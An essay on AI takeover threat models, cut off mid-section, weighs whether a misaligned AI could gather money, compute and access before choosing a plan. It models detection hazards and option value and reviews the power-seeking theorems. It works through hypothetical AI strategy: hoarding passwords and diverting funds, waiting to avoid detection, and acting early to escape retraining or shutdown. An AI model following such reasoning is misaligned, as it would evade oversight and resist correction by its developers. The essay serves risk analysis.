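# Gathering resources without a takeover plan: how far the strategy could carry a misaligned AI

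## The argument for gathering resources before choosing a plan

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more AI systems gain irreversible control over human affairs. Most accounts involve a misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. People who study the risk disagree about how such a system could start as a program doing other people's work on their computers and end up with lasting control of the world, and much of the disagreement is about how much foresight it would need.

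Sceptics point out that the world is very hard to predict. *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*, an essay by the computer scientists Barak and Edelman, makes this one of its points. A path to power that takes years runs through elections, product launches, accidents and the decisions of many people who are reacting to one another. Small errors in the forecast grow with every step, so a plan of forty steps may be worth little more than a plan of three.

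One argument is that a misaligned AI would not have to plan its whole path to takeover in advance. With an accumulate-first strategy, it could gather money, computing power, access to other systems and human allies, which are useful for almost any plan, and choose a specific plan later. People often do something similar. A graduate with no career in mind can still save money and stay on good terms with former teachers. It is harder to say how far this approach would carry an AI, because, unlike the graduate, it might face organised efforts to stop it.

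### Why many different goals call for the same means

The reply rests on an idea that goes back to *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007). Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his presentation of the paper, was a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play once it is switched off, so it has a reason to resist being switched off. More space, time, energy and matter would help it play, so it has a reason to acquire those too, and nothing in its goal gives it a reason to care whom it hurts in the process. The robot has these reasons because of its chess goal, even though nobody built in a wish to survive or to own things.

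Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, named the claim instrumental convergence in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that a few intermediate goals raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed five: survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Few people feel an urge to fill in a tax return, but most do it because many of their other aims would suffer if they didn't. An agent can keep gathering resources even when its goal seems limited. An AI whose goal is to make 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check that it had made them, as long as checking didn't require giving up something it valued more.

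Money, compute and allies are all forms of what the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith calls power. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he uses the word, roughly, for the kind of thing that is useful to many agents with different goals in a shared environment. Alexander Turner and colleagues have tried to express this idea in theorems.

Bostrom's argument for unlimited resource acquisition is strongest for a "singleton", an agent with no serious rivals, that already has the technology to gather resources easily. He wrote that an agent without that technology may often find that investing in more resources is not worthwhile, and that the same may hold for an agent competing with others of similar power. He added that rivalry between such agents complicates the picture in ways that he and his colleagues did not yet fully understand. These caveats matter a great deal for the accumulate-first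 strategy, because an AI at the start of a takeover attempt has no such technology and operates among several billion people, their companies and their governments.

### Bostrom's scenario, in which the plan comes first

Bostrom described a takeover in detail two years later, in his book *Superintelligence*. A central term in the book is "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to impose one's will on everyone else. His scenario has four stages, which Katja Grace summarised for a reading group in *Superintelligence 8*.

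Bostrom's scenario begins with researchers who build a "seed AI", a system that can improve itself, although its programmers do most of the work at first. The second stage begins when the AI becomes better than they are at designing AI. Each improvement then speeds up the next, and the AI's abilities increase rapidly. By the end of this stage, it may have what Bostrom calls superpowers in six areas: amplifying its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economic productivity. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation.

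Next, the AI prepares covertly. It uses its strategic skill to work out a robust long-term plan and acts docile so that its programmers suspect nothing. If they have confined it, it talks or hacks its way out. It may then earn or steal money and buy computing power, data and human help. In the final stage, once it is strong enough to do without secrecy, it carries out the plan openly, perhaps starting with a strike that kills the humans who could oppose it.

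Bostrom's AI gathers resources after it has a plan, in order to carry out that plan, and by then it out-thinks everyone else put together. Planning first leaves the scenario open to the objection about foresight, because a robust plan for overcoming an unwilling world involves the sort of long-range prediction that Barak and Edelman doubt.

In the accumulate-first picture, the AI needs neither an early plan nor superpowers. Suppose a company deploys an AI agent to handle its purchasing. The agent might keep copies of passwords it comes across, divert small sums to an account it controls and make itself hard to replace, without having decided whether to aim for a coup, a monopoly or a bargain with some government. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) lists both gradual accrual of power and resources and rapid destruction as routes to AI control of the future, and either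 would be enough for the case for existential risk that it outlines. *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, an essay from the Institute of Art and Ideas, argues that a digital system that does not age can plan over spans that humans hardly think about, and so may prefer restrained, covert action to a sudden attack.

### The strategy as five premises

Carlsmith's report offers a useful model for examining this sort of claim. He broke the case for catastrophe from power-seeking AI into six premises, gave each a rough probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, and arrived at about 5% by 2070, a figure he raised to above 10% in May 2022. The accumulate-first argument divides in the same way:

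1. Some resources help on most routes to power.
2. An agent can recognise moves that gain such resources without seeing how the sequence ends.
3. It can win those resources from whoever else wants or guards them.
4. It can hold them without provoking a response that stops it.
5. It can later turn them into control that people cannot reverse.

All five premises have to hold, so moderate doubts about each add up quickly. Purely as an illustration, if each premise had a probability of 0.8 given the ones above it, the probability that all five hold would be about 0.33. At 0.9 each it would be 0.59, and at 0.5 each 0.03. Multiplying probabilities this way can also mislead, because anyone can lower the product by splitting a claim into more pieces and attaching a little doubt to each. Carlsmith discusses this problem in an appendix on multi-step arguments.

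The premises draw on different kinds of evidence. The evidence for premise 1, that some resources help on most routes, comes from mathematics about what an agent should prefer when its goal could be almost anything, and from inventories of what money or computing power can buy. A resource is fungible if it is easy to convert into others or to use for many purposes. The inventories matter because a resource can look fungible in a model but have only one use in practice.

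Chess and Go programs are relevant to premise 2. They rely on an evaluation function, a rule that scores a position without working out how the game will end, and their success shows that an agent can recognise general advantage in at least some settings. But chess and Go have fixed rules and an agreed winner, unlike politics and business, so a separate argument is needed to show that an agent could recognise general advantage there too.

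Premise 3 concerns contested resources, which others are competing for or defending. The relevant evidence includes strategy games against live opponents and documented cases of AI agents taking money, computing power or access without permission. How people discovered those cases also bears on premise 4, which has a much longer human record in states' reactions to rising rivals and in the rules competition authorities apply to firms that grow gradually. The evidence for premise 5 comes from rich or well-armed groups that tried to use their resources to take power, with mixed results. An AI might do better or worse than these people did. Their rivals were roughly their equals in ability, whereas a very capable AI might have a greater advantage in speed over its opponents than Napoleon had over his. A weak AI would lack the legal standing and personal loyalty that human conspirators take for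 granted.

### The short case on each side

Supporters can first argue that the strategy requires little at the start, since the agent needs no superpower and no forecast beyond its next useful move. Bostrom wrote that an observer can predict which convergent goals a superintelligence will pursue without being able to predict its specific actions. Supporters can apply the same idea to the agent itself, which can know that it will want resources before it knows how it will use them. Waiting also has what economists call option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until the agent knows more.

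AI systems may also gain resources without having to seize them. In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the scenario he considers most likely to end in catastrophe. Before anything goes wrong, AI systems already design and run warehouses, factories and data centres, write most code, make most trades and do most of the monitoring of other AI systems, because people gave them that access in the ordinary course of business. Premise 3 is then close to true by default, at least for AI systems taken together.

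The strongest objections are to premise 4, and some of them come from the same talk. In the world Christiano describes, one badly behaved AI is generally not a problem, because other systems would oppose or flag it and humans would then correct it. He calls partial measures mistakes from the AI's own point of view, because an agent that bricks a server, say, is penalized and gains nothing lasting. As in a human coup, open rebellion makes sense for any one system only if the others will join in. An AI that is gathering resources has to make many partial moves, any of which might give it away, over a long period in which the other systems have no reason to side with it.

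The objection about foresight also applies here. An agent that defers its plan no longer has to predict the final outcome, but it has to predict how others will react to each thing it takes, which is among the hardest things to forecast. If people with AI help can copy whatever works, which Christiano elsewhere called the strategy-stealing assumption, the agent may gain a great deal without gaining a lead.

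Christiano himself replies to the point about detection. When developers penalise an AI for misbehaviour they have caught, training may produce a system that behaves well, or one that has learned which misbehaviour people catch. He thought it unclear which would result, and rated the outcomes in his talk as plausible at the level of "tens of percent". If training mostly produces the second kind of system, the early failures of AIs that gather resources clumsily offer little reassurance about later ones.

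A broader doubt applies to both premises 3 and 5. In a review of *Superintelligence* that Grace quotes, the computer scientist Ernest Davis denied that a large gain in intelligence must bring a similarly large gain in power. Davis took Bostrom to mean that a superintelligence would be to a human what a human is to a mouse, and he asked what would follow if the relation were more like that of an elephant to a mouse. Carlsmith similarly observes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Neither remark refutes the argument, but together they mean it needs evidence about particular resources and opponents, because great intelligence alone would not show that an AI could win those resources and use them.

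### Possible, chosen and successful

Discussions of this strategy often fail to separate three claims. The first is that the strategy is possible, meaning that an AI of some attainable ability could get from scattered resources to control in at least one scenario. The second is that a misaligned AI would choose the strategy. The third is that an AI that chose it would succeed, or would have a substantial chance of succeeding. Evidence for one claim may have very little bearing on the others.

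None of the five premises concerns motive, and they would describe a human conspiracy equally well. An AI that chooses to accumulate resources must have goals that reach far enough into the future to make the effort worthwhile, and Grace gives several reasons to doubt that AI systems will have such goals. She notes that a chess player who cares most about winning the current timed game should not spend that time gathering resources to invest in better chess. She also describes "weak pseudo-agents", systems that push towards an outcome within some range of circumstances without seeking new routes to it. Such an AI might run a retailer's operations profitably for years without ever pursuing anything beyond them. Economic pressure could favour these systems if employers prefer predictable workers to ones that pursue the firm's success in unforeseen ways.

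Even an AI with long-term goals might attempt a takeover early, or do its job and bargain, instead of accumulating resources. The IAI essay's description of a patient, immortal AI also does not fit well with a system that expects its developer to replace it within the year, unless that system expects its successors to share its goals.

Gathering resources can also succeed in part. Carlsmith's fourth premise is that AI systems seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage, and his fifth is that some of this scales up until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. An AI that gathers resources could cross the first threshold without coming near a takeover.

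Keeping the three claims separate changes how one should interpret an incident. Suppose investigators find that an AI agent has quietly acquired computing power it had no permission to use. This is some evidence that AI systems will take resources, though the agent may only have wanted to finish its task faster. It is also evidence against their succeeding, because somebody noticed. If investigators find nothing, that is equally consistent with no system having tried and with some system having tried and hidden it well.

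## What waiting to choose is worth, and what it costs

An agent that puts off choosing a plan gains if it will know more later, and loses if somebody stops it in the meantime. Economists have studied the gain since the 1970s, mostly in cases where nobody is trying to stop the person who waits. A misaligned AI would face the risk of being stopped, along with some risks that a patient human plotter would not face.

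### The dispute over long-range planning

In their 2022 essay, Barak and Edelman grant that future AI systems may process information far better than people do, but they doubt that this would help much with long-range strategy. Their main analogy is weather forecasting, where heavy computation beats simple methods by a wide margin over days to weeks. The margin shrinks for later dates, and beyond some horizon the best model does no better than a rule of thumb. They expect business and politics to be similar.

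Barak and Edelman also use evidence about human leaders to argue that fast information processing isn't the key to running a company. If it were, they say, chief executives would come from the top 0.1% of scorers on Swedish army entrance tests. Men who ran companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, while doctors scored about 1.2 above it and earned a third as much. This is weak evidence. One reader replied that chief executives' high pay and above-average scores, if anything, suggest that ability matters a good deal in the job, and that experience and imperfect hiring could explain why the very top scorers don't get it. The scores also cover only the human range, so they can't show much about a system far outside it.

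The forecasting argument is better, and one critic attacked it directly. In a chaotic system that moves within fixed bounds, such as the weather, small measurement errors grow until knowing the starting conditions no longer helps predict the system's later state. The critic pointed out that wealth and technology don't behave this way, at least on the timescales that matter here, because both have grown for a long time and remain far from any physical limit. Nobody can name the firm that will lead an industry in twenty years, but an investor who earns 7% a year over that time will end up with almost four times the money.

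Barak answered that the future has a predictable part and a chaotic part. A fairly simple rule captures the predictable part about as well as a complicated one, and the chaotic part is noise in the long run, so complicated strategies gain little. The critic disagreed, arguing that fast processes steer slower ones, so a planner can start from the slow ones and work back to what it should do this week.

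The two sides disagree less about the accumulate-first strategy than they seem to. "Get more resources" is a simple rule about the predictable part of the future, the kind of rule Barak thinks remains useful. Barak and Edelman also find an AI adviser, which recommends steps that each improve something measurable such as market share, far more plausible than an AI chief executive whose strategy might make no visible progress until the end. An agent that accumulates resources works much more like the adviser. Another reader concluded that an AI with no advantage in long-term planning would make short-term plans in areas where it does have one, such as breaking into computer networks and spreading copies of itself.

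Barak and Edelman still have two good answers. Their examples of long-horizon planning include setting up many companies to earn money and building laboratories without detection, so they would count much of the accumulation itself as the hard part. Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption also implies that people with AI help can follow the same simple rule. Dropping the long plan weakens their objection about foresight but does not resolve their doubt about whether the AI would have any advantage.

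Poor long-range forecasts also give an agent a direct reason to delay. If it can forecast ten days ahead but not ten months ahead, it should leave decisions until ten days before they must be made, as long as it loses little by waiting.

### What economists mean by option value

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and in a separate paper Claude Henry, analysed irreversible choices, such as developing a piece of wild land instead of preserving it. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restated the model in its simplest form. It has two periods, and the owner learns at the start of the second how much the land is worth in each use. An owner who waits until then can pick whichever use turns out better, which is no longer possible once the land is developed.

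Suppose the land is equally likely to be worth 10 preserved and 0 developed, or 0 preserved and 10 developed. An analyst who replaces the unknown values with their averages finds that each use is worth 5, so the choice seems not to matter. But the owner who waits gets 10 either way. Fisher defines option value as the difference between these two figures:

option value = E[max(preserve, develop)] − max(E[preserve], E[develop])

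E means the average over what might turn out to be true. The difference is 5 in this case. Fisher shows that it can never be negative, and it doesn't depend on the owner disliking risk. Turner and colleagues' theorems on power-seeking also concern keeping options open, but they average over the goals an agent might have, whereas Fisher's owner has a fixed goal and is unsure of the facts.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck arrived at the same quantity by studying business investment in their 1994 book. Fisher sets out their example of a factory that makes one widget per period for ever. Suppose the factory costs 900, a widget sells for 100 today, and the interest rate is 10%. Next year the price will move to either 150 or 50, with equal chances, and stay there. Building now is worth 200 on average. A firm that waits a year builds only if the price rises, which makes its opportunity to invest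 worth about 341 today. The right to postpone is therefore worth about 141.

Now suppose the firm waits a year but still doesn't find out where the price has settled. Its opportunity is worth about 182, less than if it had built at once, because it has lost a year's profit and learned nothing. Fisher makes the general point that without learning, "nothing would be gained by postponing a decision to exercise the option". The OECD, an intergovernmental economic policy body, treats uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more as the three conditions for waiting to have this kind of value.

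Flexibility is worth more to an agent that expects to receive more information. Jones and Ostroy (1984) made this argument in *Flexibility and Uncertainty* and used it to explain why people hold liquid assets such as cash. Epstein (1980) described the same intuition, that the prospect of better information later should discourage choices now that would limit the agent's ability to use it. The opposite of cash is what the OECD calls dedicated investment, meaning equipment that can't readily be converted to another use, such as a fishing fleet. An AI that spent its money on equipment for one particular route to power would be making this kind of investment.

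Still, waiting is not always right. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gave the rule that a firm should invest once the cost of deferring exceeds what it expects to gain by waiting. Arrow and Fisher had also said that an irreversible action can still be worth taking.

### Three routes and a detection hazard

A landowner who waits loses a year's income at worst, but a misaligned AI that waits also faces a detection hazard, the chance in each period that somebody notices it gathering resources and stops it.

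Suppose there are three possible routes to control. Exactly one of them works, and the AI has no idea which. It will find out after n periods. If it commits to a route now, it succeeds 1 time in 3. If it waits, it succeeds whenever it gets through all n periods undetected. With a constant hazard h, the probability of that is (1 − h)^n. Waiting is better when

(1 − h)^n > 1/3, or equivalently h < 1 − (1/3)^(1/n).

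| Periods until the AI knows the right route | Waiting is better if the hazard per period is below | Chance of success by waiting, if the hazard is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 95% |
| 5 | 20% | 77% |
| 10 | 10% | 60% |
| 20 | 5% | 36% |
| 50 | 2% | 8% |

If the uncertainty clears up in one period, the AI should wait even if it will probably be caught. If that takes fifty periods, the AI should wait only if its chance of being caught is no more than about 2% per period. So the case for waiting depends as much on how soon the uncertainty clears up as on how well the AI hides. Nobody knows what the chance of being caught is for a capable AI, and the closest we have to a measurement is the recorded cases of AI agents taking things without permission.

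The limit on waiting rises more slowly than the number of routes. With ten routes instead of three, committing now succeeds only 1 time in 10, and the limit for a ten-period wait rises from about 10% to about 21%.

If the AI learns nothing while it waits, it still has to guess at the end. Its chance of success is then (1 − h)^n / 3, which is lower than if it committed now whenever the hazard h is above zero. If it learns enough in ten periods to pick the right route two times in three, waiting improves its chances only when the hazard is below about 7%.

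Waiting can be worthwhile even if the AI learns nothing, because its resources grow. Suppose the right route works 30% of the time with today's resources and 90% of the time after ten periods of accumulation. Committing now succeeds 10% of the time, because the AI has to guess the right route and that route then has to work. Waiting and guessing at the end succeeds with probability 30% × (1 − h)^10, which again beats committing now if the hazard is below about 10%. If the AI also learns the right route, waiting is better at hazards up to about 20%.

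An AI that had already chosen a route could also save up for it, though, so the gain from larger resources isn't option value. Arguments for the accumulate-first strategy often skip this comparison. An AI that prepares for one route over ten periods runs roughly the same risk of detection as one that spends them gathering general resources, so that risk cancels out. The comparison then depends on how much the flexible AI gains by knowing the route instead of guessing it, and on how much better specialised preparation works. Suppose that specialised preparation works 90% of the time if the AI has guessed the right route, that it has a one-in-three chance of doing so, and that general resources work 50% of the time. Before allowing for detection, the flexible AI has a 50% chance of success and the AI with a fixed plan has 30%. The flexible AI would do worse if general resources gave it less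 than a 30% chance. The risk of detection mainly affects when to act, and it affects the choice between flexibility and a fixed plan only if one kind of preparation is easier to notice.

### When the hazard grows and when waiting teaches nothing

The hazard probably grows with the stockpile, because a small diversion of money may escape attention where a large one would not. Assuming a constant hazard therefore makes waiting look safer than it probably is. Suppose the hazard starts at 2% and rises by two percentage points each period. The AI then has a 73% chance of getting through five periods, 38% for nine and 31% for ten, so waiting ten periods is worse than guessing immediately. If the hazard had stayed at 2%, the chance of getting through all ten would have been 82%. An AI that judged the danger by its early experience would badly overestimate how long it could go on.

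The example also assumes that information arrives with time, whatever the AI does. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, called this "independent learning" and separated it from "dependent learning", where only acting produces the information. Learning is dependent when an oil company drills exploratory wells to find out whether a field off the Californian coast holds commercial quantities. It is independent when researchers study the medicinal value of a forest's plants, which they can do without felling the forest. Fisher and Hanemann thought that most of the environmental decisions economists had studied were like the forest, but they agreed that the case for some early development is stronger when only development can produce the information.

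An AI could learn some things just by watching, such as who wins an election or whether a law changes. But to find out whether a bank's fraud checks catch a certain kind of transfer, it would probably have to make one.

The three-route example can allow for this too. Suppose the AI learns nothing by waiting but can find out whether a route works by running a small trial, and each trial exposes it with probability p. It needs at most two trials, because if two routes fail the third must be the right one. It finds the route on the first trial one time in three and otherwise needs a second, so it succeeds with probability (1 − p)/3 + 2(1 − p)²/3. That is better than guessing whenever p is below one half, so in this example the AI should be willing to take large risks to test its options.

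The weak point is the assumption that a small trial settles the question. An AI can check whether a stolen password works, but it can't stage a small coup to see whether the army would obey. Waiting for the answer is useless when the only real test is the attempt itself. This may apply to the routes that matter most, since the reactions of soldiers, voters and rival governments are hard to test in advance. Fisher and Hanemann likewise held that the right policy depends on how much action it takes to produce the information.

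### Why an AI may be unable to wait

Human conspirators can usually count on wanting roughly the same thing next year, but an AI system's developers may retrain it and change its goals. Judged by its present goals, that could be as bad as being caught. The developers may also replace it with a newer model, or another AI with different goals might gain control first.

These risks add to the risk of detection, and even modest ones add up quickly. Suppose each period of the ten-period wait is a month, and that each month there is a 3% chance of detection, a 4% chance that retraining changes the AI's goals, and a 4% chance that the developer retires it (an average life of about two years). If detection were the only risk, the AI would have a 74% chance of getting through the wait. With all three, it has a 33% chance, slightly less than its chance of success if it commits at once.

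If other AI systems improve security so much during the wait that every route is half as likely to work, the highest hazard at which a ten-month wait is still worthwhile falls from about 10% to 4%. Barak and Edelman have this scenario in mind when they say that a future AI would have to outmatch future people, who will have AI tools of their own.

One writer on an online forum argued that such pressures might lead an AI to attempt a takeover earlier than people usually assume. The writer expected the weakest AI capable of a serious attempt to be superhuman at some tasks and below human level at many others. If an AI like that concluded that its goals might not survive the next round of training, it might act while still poorly prepared. Defences that a superintelligence could foresee and counter might then work against this weaker AI.

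The writer considered the counterargument that an AI that understands its training might perform well whatever its goals were, to avoid correction. Training would then put no pressure on those goals to change. The writer replied that there would be no pressure to preserve them either, so they could drift as a side effect of other changes. A capable enough AI might learn to steer its own training and protect its goals, but it would have to do so before it became able to attempt a takeover.

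Goals may also change gradually, and an AI might accept a successor whose goals were close to its own. If it valued the successor's success half as much as its own, a 4% chance of replacement would count as roughly 2%. The writer suggested that an AI would compare how fast its goals decay with how fast its prospects improve, and pick a compromise date. That may be hard to do, because each small change might seem worth accepting for better odds, and an AI whose goals had already moved halfway might no longer care about the half it had lost. Its goals could change completely without it ever wanting to act.

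Others in the discussion questioned whether takeover and patience are the only choices. An AI with unusual goals could trade with people, seek legal rights or argue publicly for what it wants, and its arguments might outlast it. In the three-route example, suppose open bargaining would reliably get the AI 40% of what it wants. Committing at once, with a 1 in 3 chance of success, is then worse than bargaining, and waiting ten periods is better only if the hazard is below about 9% per period. Bargaining may be hard to combine with gathering resources, because people who catch an AI hoarding money and passwords are unlikely to trust its offers.

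Participants also disagreed about whether an AI would weigh this sensibly. One expected any system with more than about a 5% chance of disempowering humanity to reason quite well. The writer accepted this for reasoning about the outside world, but doubted that it would extend to how an AI treats its own future selves, since training may never have selected for that. Some systems might therefore attempt a breakout too early and others wait too long. Another participant thought overconfidence alone made premature attempts very likely.

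## What the theorems on power-seeking prove

Suppose one action leads an agent to a single final outcome, and another lets it choose later among three others. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's goals might treat every ranking of the four outcomes as equally likely. Each outcome is then the agent's favourite in 1 case out of 4, so in 3 cases out of 4 the agent does better by keeping the choice open. If it could keep 99 outcomes open instead of three, it would do better in 99 cases out of 100.

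This calculation contains most of the idea behind the formal work on power-seeking, and it works without assuming that the agent wants to survive or to own anything. It does assume that every ranking is equally likely and that these four outcomes are the right ones to count. Critics have attacked both assumptions.

### POWER and the two rooms

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the idea into theorems using Markov decision processes, a standard model in reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by reward. The model world has a finite number of states, and each action moves the agent to another state, sometimes with an element of chance. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving each state a number. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward one step away count γ times as much as the same reward now.

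Turner and colleagues take power to mean the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure it at a state s, they draw a reward function R from some probability distribution, work out the best total reward that an agent with that goal could collect from s, and average over many draws:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

V is the best total and E is the average. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

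The running example has three exits from a starting point. One leads to a shutdown state, where the agent stays for ever. The other two lead to rooms that the agent can't leave, each with two places. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in either place. In the left-hand room, it can stay only in the lower place and has to step back whenever it visits the upper one. Suppose the reward of every state is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The shutdown state then has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw, and a place in the right-hand room has 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. The lower place on the left has about 0.59 when γ is 0.9, because an agent that prefers the upper place can be there only every other step.

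These figures depend on the distribution. If the only possible goal were to reach the shutdown state, that state would have the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore define "most reward functions" without choosing a distribution. They start with any reward function and list every version of it that can be made by rearranging its rewards among the states. They then compare two states or actions under each version. One is better for most reward functions if, for every starting function, it is better under at least as many versions as the other. In the four-outcome case, a goal that values one outcome at 1 and everything else at 0 has four versions, and three of them put the 1 on an outcome that the open choice keeps available.

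In the left-hand room the agent can either stay in the lower place or alternate between the two. In the right-hand room it can do the equivalent of both, and it can also stay in the other place. Turner and colleagues prove two main results about options. The first is that a state with more options in this sense has more POWER for most reward functions. The second is that, of two actions, the one leading to more options is optimal for most reward functions, as long as the agent can reach the states they lead to only by taking one of those two actions. Both results hold at every discount rate. The main step in the proof is to swap the labels of the rooms. This turns every reward function that favours going left into one that favours going right, so the functions that favour left can never be a majority.

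Another theorem covers agents that care only about their average reward in the very long run. These agents tend to end up in larger sets of states where they can remain. Shutdown is one such state and leads to no others, so they tend to avoid it. Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man, with the game's score replaced by arbitrary rewards. A player that stays alive can reach thousands of states that last, so most reward functions favour staying alive, although few of them resemble the game's score.

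The original theorems guarantee only that at least half of reward functions favor power-seeking, so an even split would satisfy them. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli raised this minimum to three-quarters for avoiding shutdown in the two-room example, which matches the four-outcome case. They showed that more symmetry in the environment strengthens the tendency, and suggested that perhaps one reward function in a million would make dying at once the best choice for Pac-Man.

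The theorems aren't about resources. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents with long horizons would accumulate resources to the detriment of others. They proved their results for agents that always act optimally, in finite worlds that the agent can see in full. They expect the main conclusions to carry over to real, imperfect systems but haven't shown that they do. They also give an example in which moving towards POWER is a detour for most reward functions. This can happen because POWER is an average, so a few goals with excellent prospects can raise it even when most goals are better served elsewhere.

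The theorems also fit the accumulate-first strategy imperfectly because a misaligned AI, like Fisher's landowner, would know its own goal and be unsure only of the facts. The same arithmetic works if the four outcomes are four routes to that goal, each equally likely to turn out best. But the AI will have its own opinion of the routes, so they will no longer be interchangeable. If it thinks one route has a 60% chance of being the best, it should take that route even if doing so closes off the other three.

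### Tarsney's notions of power

The philosopher Christian Tarsney wanted a result that didn't depend on the reinforcement-learning model, so in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) he used a decision tree, in which choices and chance events lead to one of at least three final outcomes. The agent gives each outcome a utility and maximises expected utility. Each strategy produces a lottery, meaning a probability for each outcome. Roughly, an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

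Tarsney assumes only three things about his "random agent", whose utility function is unknown. No outcome is more likely than another to have a given utility, the observer can't rule out any kind of utility function in advance, and the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. He then makes "a wider range" precise in several ways and asks how a random agent would choose between two positions, X and Y.

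| Notion of power | X gives more power than Y if | What a random agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers every lottery that Y does, and others too | It is more likely to choose X, but not certain to |
| Interiority | Y's lotteries all lie strictly inside the range X offers | It chooses X with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | X offers more than Y after relabelling the outcomes | It is at least as likely to choose X as Y |
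| Permuted interiority | Y's lotteries, after relabelling, lie strictly inside X's range | It is more likely to choose X, but not certain to |

Interiority most closely matches premise 1 of the accumulate-first argument, that some resources help on most routes. Extra money, energy or computing power might raise an agent's chance of success whatever its goal, and so widen its range in every direction. The agent would then be certain to choose the resource, and would accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get it. Tarsney warns that this match is heavily idealised, because a real resource rarely helps with every possible goal.

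Permuted inclusion is closer to the everyday idea that power depends on how many outcomes an agent controls, not which ones. Tarsney proves less about it, and one of his examples shows why. Position Y gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Position X lets the agent choose between two lotteries, (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the labels of outcomes 1 and 2 turns Y's only lottery into one of X's, so X gives more power by this definition. But an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 will choose Y, and an agent with the opposite preference will choose X. The two preferences are equally likely, so the extra option in X doesn't make the agent more likely to choose it.

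Most real options don't fall into any of these rankings, because each action opens some possibilities and closes others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions could always predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. His proof compares two positions with four possible outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out any one outcome and has an equal chance of the other three. In the second, it can raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, which leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that finds one outcome terrible and the rest fine prefers the first position, where its expected utility is 1 rather than 5/6. An agent that wants one outcome and has no use for the rest prefers the second, where its expected utility is 1/2 rather than 1/3. An observer therefore can't say which position gives more power without knowing something about the agent's goals.

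The theorems allow better predictions when absolute power is within reach. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome with certainty, so no position could be better for it, whatever it wanted. Near-absolute power is almost as good. Tarsney concludes that the prospect would tempt most agents, unless their alternatives were already very good or the attempt required very large sacrifices. He contrasts this with a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people can't hope for absolute power, and pursuing power is risky and means giving up other things they want. We can predict rather little from the theorems in that world.

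The formal case for power-seeking is strongest for an AI close to taking control and weakest for one that has only a few passwords and a small account. This is a problem for the accumulate-first strategy, because an AI following it starts in the second position.

### Gallow's agent with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow also starts from randomly selected desires but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. He finds that an agent with such desires would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, or give it more choices later. He doesn't find a bias towards power as such.

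A simple example shows the bias against chance. Suppose an agent can choose one outcome for certain, a second for certain, or a coin toss between two others, and its utilities for all four are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The coin toss is best about 29% of the time, rather than a third, because an average of two utilities is less often extreme than a single utility. Gathering resources in secret leaves a lot to chance if people might notice, so this bias could work against the strategy early on.

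Gallow had proved that if an agent with random desires settles on a whole plan in advance and sticks to it, it is as likely to prefer any one plan to another as the reverse. In an exchange about a draft of his paper, a reader replied that most such agents would still gain power early, because many more plans begin that way. Both can be right, as in the four-outcome case, where each of the four plans is equally likely to be best but three of them begin by keeping the choice open. Gallow accepted that more plans seek power, but he thought another bias worked against those plans and said he wasn't at all confident about the overall result.

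Gallow also objected that if power is defined as the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without giving anything up, it is trivially useful to have. Tarsney replied that simple results can still be informative. His own results show that an agent may give something up or take risks to get power. They also cover narrower goals such as survival, since a living agent can do nothing, as a dead one must, or do something else. Free information is covered too, because the agent can always ignore it and so never loses an option.

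A bias towards keeping its options open may be enough for the early part of the strategy, because an AI that holds cash and access to other systems for that reason behaves much like one that wants power. Gallow's finding is a bigger problem for the later part. He argues that disempowering people might not preserve an AI's options, since it would leave fewer agents to deal with. A preference for keeping options open is also much weaker than a drive to secure as many options as possible.

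### Thorstad's three challenges

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, begins by distinguishing the claim that power would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goals from the claim that the agent would pursue power, which many statements of instrumental convergence don't clearly separate. Money would help David Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for catastrophe needs an even stronger claim, that a wide range of agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He gives three reasons to doubt that Turner and colleagues' results support that claim.

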